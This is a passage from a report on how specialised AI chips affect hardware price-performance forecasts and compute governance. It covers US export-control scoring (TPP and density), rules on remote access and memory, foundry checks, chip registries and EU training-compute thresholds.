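This is the catch-up formula with a yearly growth rate instead of a doubling time. If a project becomes affordable once computing is 100 times cheaper, the wait is 15.3 years without the new chip and 11.7 years with it. The growth rate stays at 35%, so the next hundredfold improvement takes another 15.3 years.

A lasting increase in the growth rate has a very different effect. The table shows how much more computing a dollar buys in each case than it does today.

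| Years from now | 35% a year | 35% a year, plus a threefold gain at the start | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 times | 13 times | 7.6 times |
| 10 | 20 times | 60 times | 58 times |
| 20 | 400 times | 1,200 times | 3,300 times |

The one-off gain adds more computing power than the faster growth rate for the first ten years, and less after that. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends mainly on the size of the one-off gain, and a forecast for 2045 mainly on the growth rate.

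A one-off gain rarely arrives all at once, because buyers replace their chips gradually and designers need several generations to get the most from a new idea. If the threefold gain is spread over five years, growth during that time is 68% a year instead of 35%. Extrapolating the 68% for another ten years would give a 180-fold improvement, but the true figure would be 20-fold because growth would return to 35%.

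A similar shift, toward Google's TPUs, may be happening now. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. If every buyer could switch to it at that price, the average would rise 2.6-fold, a one-time gain equal to 2.4 years of growth at 49% a year. The real gain would be smaller, because the comparison uses the price Google pays its suppliers. But buyers do seem to be shifting toward TPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. While the share of TPUs is rising, average price-performance can grow faster than that of any single family of chips.

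A one-off gain also matters less when computing power is already growing quickly. With training computation growing fivefold a year, a threefold gain brings a milestone forward by only eight months.

A gain that applies to only part of the work is worth even less. Suppose chips built for a single model cut the cost of running models tenfold but did not change the cost of training. If a company spends half its computing budget on each, the cost of its present work falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was. That 1.8-fold gain equals a year and a half of growth at 49% a year, whereas a tenfold gain on all the work would equal almost six years.

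### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasters who add a speed-up for AI chips to their trend may count it twice, because the trend may already include it. Suppose that a dollar buys 30 times as much AI computing at the end of a nine-year period as at the start, which is growth of 46% a year. If matrix units and less precise numbers account for a factor of three, everything else accounts for the remaining tenfold gain, or 29% a year.

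Extrapolating the 46% annual growth for nine more years gives another 30-fold gain, which already assumes that designers will find a second threefold improvement of this kind. A forecaster who then multiplies by three "for specialised hardware" gets 90-fold and assumes two new improvements of this kind. A consistent forecast would be tenfold growth with no new specialisation gain, or 30-fold growth with one.

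Whether a trend already includes a particular gain depends on how operations were counted. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit operations, so it leaves out the benefit of lower precision. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A forecast based on the 32-bit trend can include this speedup once, but only for programs that still use 32-bit numbers. AI developers switched to lower precision years ago, so for them it isn't a future gain.

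Epoch AI adjusts the 49% trend for precision, so the trend includes the benefit of matrix units but not of simply using shorter numbers. A forecaster could reasonably add a factor of up to two for a move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, if the models still work well enough. After that, the number of bits can be halved at most twice more, to one.

Forecasters have a good argument for extrapolating the overall trend without separating out one-off gains. Much of past progress may have come from a series of these, including the move to GPUs, then matrix units, then lower precision. If engineers keep finding new ones, a simple extrapolation will be about right, as Muehlhauser's argument suggests. It will be too high if such gains become rarer as the field matures, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect for deep learning.

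### Telling a jump from a faster trend

Recent data cover too short a period to show which is happening. Epoch AI's 49% growth figure is an average over only 12 quarters, and most of that growth came from one new generation of Nvidia chips.

If specialised chips improved by 50% a year and less specialised ones by 35%, the ratio between them would grow by 11% a year. After three years it would have grown by 37%, which errors in the price data could easily hide. After ten years it would have almost tripled. The most useful evidence is therefore the ratio between the two kinds of chip over many generations, because a one-off gain raises it only once, while a faster trend keeps raising it.

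To make that comparison, researchers need each chip's speed at a fixed precision, with and without its matrix units. They also need each chip's manufacturing node and transistor count to remove the part of the gain that comes from fabrication, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff did. Epoch AI has collected speeds in different number formats, chip areas and release prices for many AI chips, but a lot of the entries are blank.

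The prices being compared also have to cover the same components. An earlier Epoch AI series included the cost of servers and the connections between chips, while the newest covers only the chip and its card or module.

Measured speed on a fixed task would be a better basis for forecasts than rated speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The extra growth could have come from faster memory, better software or chips that suit the work better. Running the same model with the same software on successive chips would show how much of the extra growth came from the hardware.

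The evidence so far gives little support for a separate, faster trend for custom chips, since Google's TPUs have lost their once large lead in rated speed over Nvidia's GPUs. GPUs improve faster than CPUs, but by Prather's figures their lead over a whole CPU grows by only about 6% a year. Programs that can use all of a CPU's cores therefore get most of the benefit of moving to a GPU from the initial jump.

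## What the question means for rules on AI chips

Governments that want to control who can build powerful AI have to count computing power, and custom chips make that harder. They focus on hardware because it is easier to control than software or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons. First, training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a datacentre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Second, a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, but keeping people away from data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. Third, computing power is easy to measure and report. Fourth, a few companies dominate the key steps of chip production, including design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

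A government that uses these properties can see who is developing advanced AI, and can influence which systems get built, when, and by whom. This would be simplest if all AI ran on one company's GPUs. With custom chips, regulators need a definition that covers very different designs, and they have more chip designers to watch.

### How US rules score a chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. It simplified its definition a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

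TPP = 2 × M × b.

M is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which counts as two operations on datasheets. The variable b is the number of bits in the longer of the two multiplied numbers. Doubling the speed by halving the precision leaves the score unchanged. If a chip can work at several precisions, its highest score is used.

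A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. That area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, which foundries use on newer nodes.

A chip belongs to the strictest class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A less strict class covers datacentre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the same TPP limits for the strictest class.

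Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which already includes the factor of two, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A single chip can't be much larger than 830 square millimetres, so the H100's density is 19 or more. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 3,958, but the density would stay the same, so all four would still be in the strictest class.

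The same calculation works for a custom chip. Amazon's Trainium3 does 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,136. BIS lists TPUs, FPGAs and ASICs alongside GPUs, so a maker can't avoid the controls by calling its chip something other than a GPU.

BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for datacentres. Many consumer products are exempt for now, but the limit is fixed and chips keep improving. A line of gaming chips with a TPP of 1,200 today would reach 4,800 in three years if its speed doubled every 1.5 years.

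### What the score leaves out

TPP does not measure memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a language model. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the speed of Nvidia's H200 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, although the H200 has faster memory.

Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. But it reads 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. For one user of Llama 3 8B with 16-bit weights, that limits the H20 to 250 tokens per second and the H100 to 210, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

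In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data to AI processors. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, earlier controls on AI hardware had focused on the processors. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing some exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, 2026). A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 billion bytes per second. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which data can move between the processor and its main memory chips, according to JD Supra.

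BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. On paper, Trainium3 also qualifies, with a TPP of 20,136 and a bandwidth of 4,900 billion bytes per second, although the rule sets other conditions too. So a limit chosen with older GPUs in mind can also allow a custom chip made on a 3-nanometre process.

A chip built for a single model is harder to score. Taalas claims that its HC1 produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 8B. Each token takes about one multiply-accumulate step for each of the model's 8 billion weights, so the chip does about 136 trillion steps per second. If the longer number in each multiplication has 8 bits, then

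TPP = 2 × 136 × 8 = 2,176.

At that score, a chip larger than 680 square millimetres would have a density below 3.2 and fall outside both classes. The true score could be higher, because BIS counts theoretical peak speed and 17,000 tokens is the speed for one user. It could also be unclear what to count. For example, a circuit that always multiplies by 5 doesn't need a multiplier. It can shift a binary number two places to multiply it by 4 and then add the original.

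By this estimate, the HC1 has a seventh of the H100's TPP but is about 80 times as fast for one user. The HC1 isn't 80 times as useful, because an H100 could produce about 124,000 tokens per second in total if it kept all its multipliers busy serving many users, and it can also train models and run new ones. TPP is therefore a reasonable guide to total output, but a poor one to how quickly a single AI system can respond. The limit on DRAM bandwidth doesn't address the HC1's speed either, because the chip already holds its weights.

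TPP also leaves out custom chips that don't multiply and accumulate. Deep Blue's chips would probably have scored close to zero, and so would Bitcoin miners. This helps a regulator who wants to control AI chips without restricting other large custom chips. But the definition covers only "digital processing units", so a fully analog neural-network chip could fall outside it even if it was useful for AI.

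BIS has had to change its measures before. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it replaced a count of theoretical operations with one based on floating-point operations. Google's first TPU would have scored zero on the newer measure, because its multipliers work only on whole numbers.

### The rules in late 2026

The most recent change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with renting chips. Companies based in China couldn't legally buy the most advanced US chips, but they apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as datacentres there served Chinese customers.

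A new US rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that listed chips will go to a datacentre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to linked datacentres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work between sites (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

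| Chip | TPP | Number of chips that reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU (2015) | 736 | not listed |
| Taalas HC1 (2026), estimated from its speed for one user | 2,176 | possibly not listed |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 20,136 | 596 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 36,912 | 326 |

Counting TPP works better here than counting chips, because an operator reaches the limit with fewer than half as many Ironwoods as H100s. The rule also matters for custom chips because cloud companies such as Google rent out much of their computing power without selling the hardware.

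Datacentres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks. An operator could run these on the same chips as a language model, so regulators have to know what the chips are running as well as where they are.

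Before November, exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some buyers with US headquarters. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

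The repeal removes a control on the export of certain model weights. This could matter for single-model chips, because anyone who ships such a chip also ships the weights. The repeal makes no difference for chips with Llama built in, because Meta publishes Llama's weights, but a company could also build a model with unpublished weights into silicon.

The legal basis for controlling rented computing power is in dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover rental services, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

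### Many designers, few factories

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and many start-ups now design AI chips, but most of them rely on the same suppliers. In 2016, TSMC had 59% of the world market for contract chip manufacturing, GlobalFoundries 11%, UMC 9% and SMIC 6%, according to Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all high-bandwidth memory.

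A newcomer can't easily build its own advanced factory. Hwang puts the cost of one at up to $20 billion, far more than even the highest estimates for designing a single chip. Specialisation has therefore increased the number of designers much more than the number of manufacturers, and a regulator can still reach most designers through a few factories.

US rules also apply to many chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over some foreign goods made with US technology, design software or manufacturing equipment. A custom chip designed in one country and manufactured in another can therefore need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

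A foundry knows a customer's layout but may not know what the chip is for. BIS's export list has an entry for custom chips whose function the manufacturer doesn't know. In January 2025 BIS responded to requests for clearer procedures with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that certain advanced logic chips are datacentre AI chips in the strictest class, unless they can show otherwise or the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.

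The November rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that only designers based in certain allied countries or Taiwan can be "authorized". Israeli designers can't, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Licensing controls at the foundry affect small designers more than Nvidia or Google, which are established and have large legal departments. If a custom chip's rivals double in speed every 1.5 years, waiting a year for a licence reduces its speed lead by a factor of about 1.6. The controls could therefore slow the growth in the number of AI chip designs, even though their purpose is to keep chips out of certain countries.

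### Chinese chips outside the usual supply chain

China is building its own chip supply chain. Hwang describes a 2014 government plan to lead in every part of the chip industry by 2030, with $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money. Huawei is now the largest supplier of AI computing power in China, though its share of the world total is still small. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes most of Huawei's Ascend chips.

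US controls on manufacturing equipment keep Chinese foundries behind TSMC. A dedicated chip design can make up for some of this lag, as Galileo did in simulation against GPUs made on newer nodes, but only until rivals use the same ideas in chips made on better processes.

Single-model chips could weaken the memory controls in particular. A chip with built-in weights doesn't need high-bandwidth memory to read them, so a Chinese company could make one without the foreign memory that GPUs depend on. But if built-in weights shrink as much as arithmetic circuits do, a model that fits on one 3-nanometre chip would need about seven chips at 12 nanometres. The company would also need other hardware to train the model.

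### Registries, location checks and usage reports

Export licences apply when someone ships a chip or changes its use, but some researchers want to monitor chips throughout their lives. A registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. Malaysia is moving in this direction. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November that datacentres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If officials took "GPU" literally, the record would omit TPUs and other custom chips.

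A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check fails if someone extracts the key, so every chip design needs secure storage for it.

Usage reports would go further by having the chip keep a tamper-resistant record of how much work it did and how much data it exchanged with other chips. This record could help an inspector tell a large training run from ordinary use.

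These proposals are simplest to carry out when there are few chip designs. When there are many, each maker has to add the security features, and someone has to test every version. A company can often add functions to a programmable chip with new software, but it has to build them into a fixed chip before manufacture. FPGAs cause a different problem because their owners can load new circuits after the registry has recorded the chips.

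The number of designs matters less if a few of them provide most of the computing power. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon took part, a scheme would cover most new chips. Chips sold before it began would lack the features, but if total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they would provide only about 6% of it after three years.

Some custom chips would be easier to monitor than GPUs, which can be used for almost anything. An inspector who finds a thousand HC1s knows which model they run and that they aren't training a new one.

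Monitoring computing power through electricity use is harder when chip designs differ in efficiency. On Google's own workloads in 2015, the first TPU did about 37 times as much work per watt as a K80 GPU chip, so an estimate based on electricity use alone could have been wrong by that factor. Today's leading GPUs and TPUs are much closer in efficiency, but a new kind of chip could again be far more efficient than the rest.

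### Counting training operations on fixed circuits

Some laws set a limit on the work that goes into a model instead of the hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. For most language models, a common estimate is

operations = 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

To make its prediction, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the limit.

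This estimate doesn't depend on the chip, so it works for fixed circuits that do the same mathematics as a GPU. The November rule allows a datacentre with 12 million TPP, which can do 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it would do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, enough to train a model above the EU limit.

Operations are harder to count when a custom chip uses a different kind of arithmetic. The chips in Anton avoided floating-point numbers almost entirely, and a training chip could do the same. Read literally, a limit on floating-point operations wouldn't apply to the whole-number operations such a chip performs. A regulator can fix this by counting those operations too, as BIS does in TPP.

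Shortcuts make operations harder to count. The Winograd transform gives the same result with fewer multiplications, and a lookup table can replace a long calculation with a single read from memory. The regulator then has to choose whether to count the operations the circuit performs or those an ordinary processor would need for the same result. Estimates of Deep Blue's power ranged from 0.4 trillion to 8 trillion instructions per second because people made the second kind of count in different ways. An agreed formula based on the model's size and training data avoids most of this problem, but only while developers keep training models in roughly the same way.

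Single-model chips could also contribute to training indirectly, because a developer could use them to generate millions of training texts for a new model. A limit that counts only the computation used to train the new model would miss the computation used to generate those texts.

### Hwang's argument about specialisation and control

Hwang considered in 2018 how specialised chips would change who controls AI. He expected training to stay in a small number of datacentres, owned or rented by organisations with a lot of money, because it needed so much computing power. But he thought trained models could move from the cloud into small devices, because FPGAs and ASICs used less energy.

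He saw risks and benefits in this. Cheap, low-power cameras could recognise people even without a good internet connection, which would make surveillance easier. Someone using AI to cause harm could avoid cloud companies that might notice and stop it. But a phone with its own AI chip could sort a family's photos without sending them to a company's servers.

Hwang also warned that flaws would be harder to repair. A cloud company can replace a biased or insecure model for all its users at once, but a model wired into a chip may stay in use until someone replaces the chip. He thought regulators might therefore require more testing before release. Taalas's HC1 allows small adjustments to its model, but a serious flaw in the weights could require new chips.

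He still considered hardware a good point of control, because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor than that of software or data. But he cautioned that this might not last, because researchers might find ways to train with much less computing power or to divide training among many separate devices. Restricting access to chips could encourage them to look for such methods.

So far, training has stayed concentrated, as Hwang expected. Google and Amazon use their custom chips mainly in large datacentres, and the latest ones score far above BIS's limits. Specialisation makes these chips easier to control. Gaming and AI GPUs can share most of their design, so a broad rule on GPUs may affect ordinary buyers, but a rule on TPUs would not affect gamers.

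Chip rules give governments less control over the use of trained models. Each device needs only enough computing power for its own user, and a dedicated chip can provide that with a low total processing performance (TPP). Lowering the TPP limits to include such chips would also cover phones, cars and cameras, where specialised AI circuits are now common. A government would therefore have to either license a huge number of consumer products or accept that its controls mostly cover training and large-scale use.
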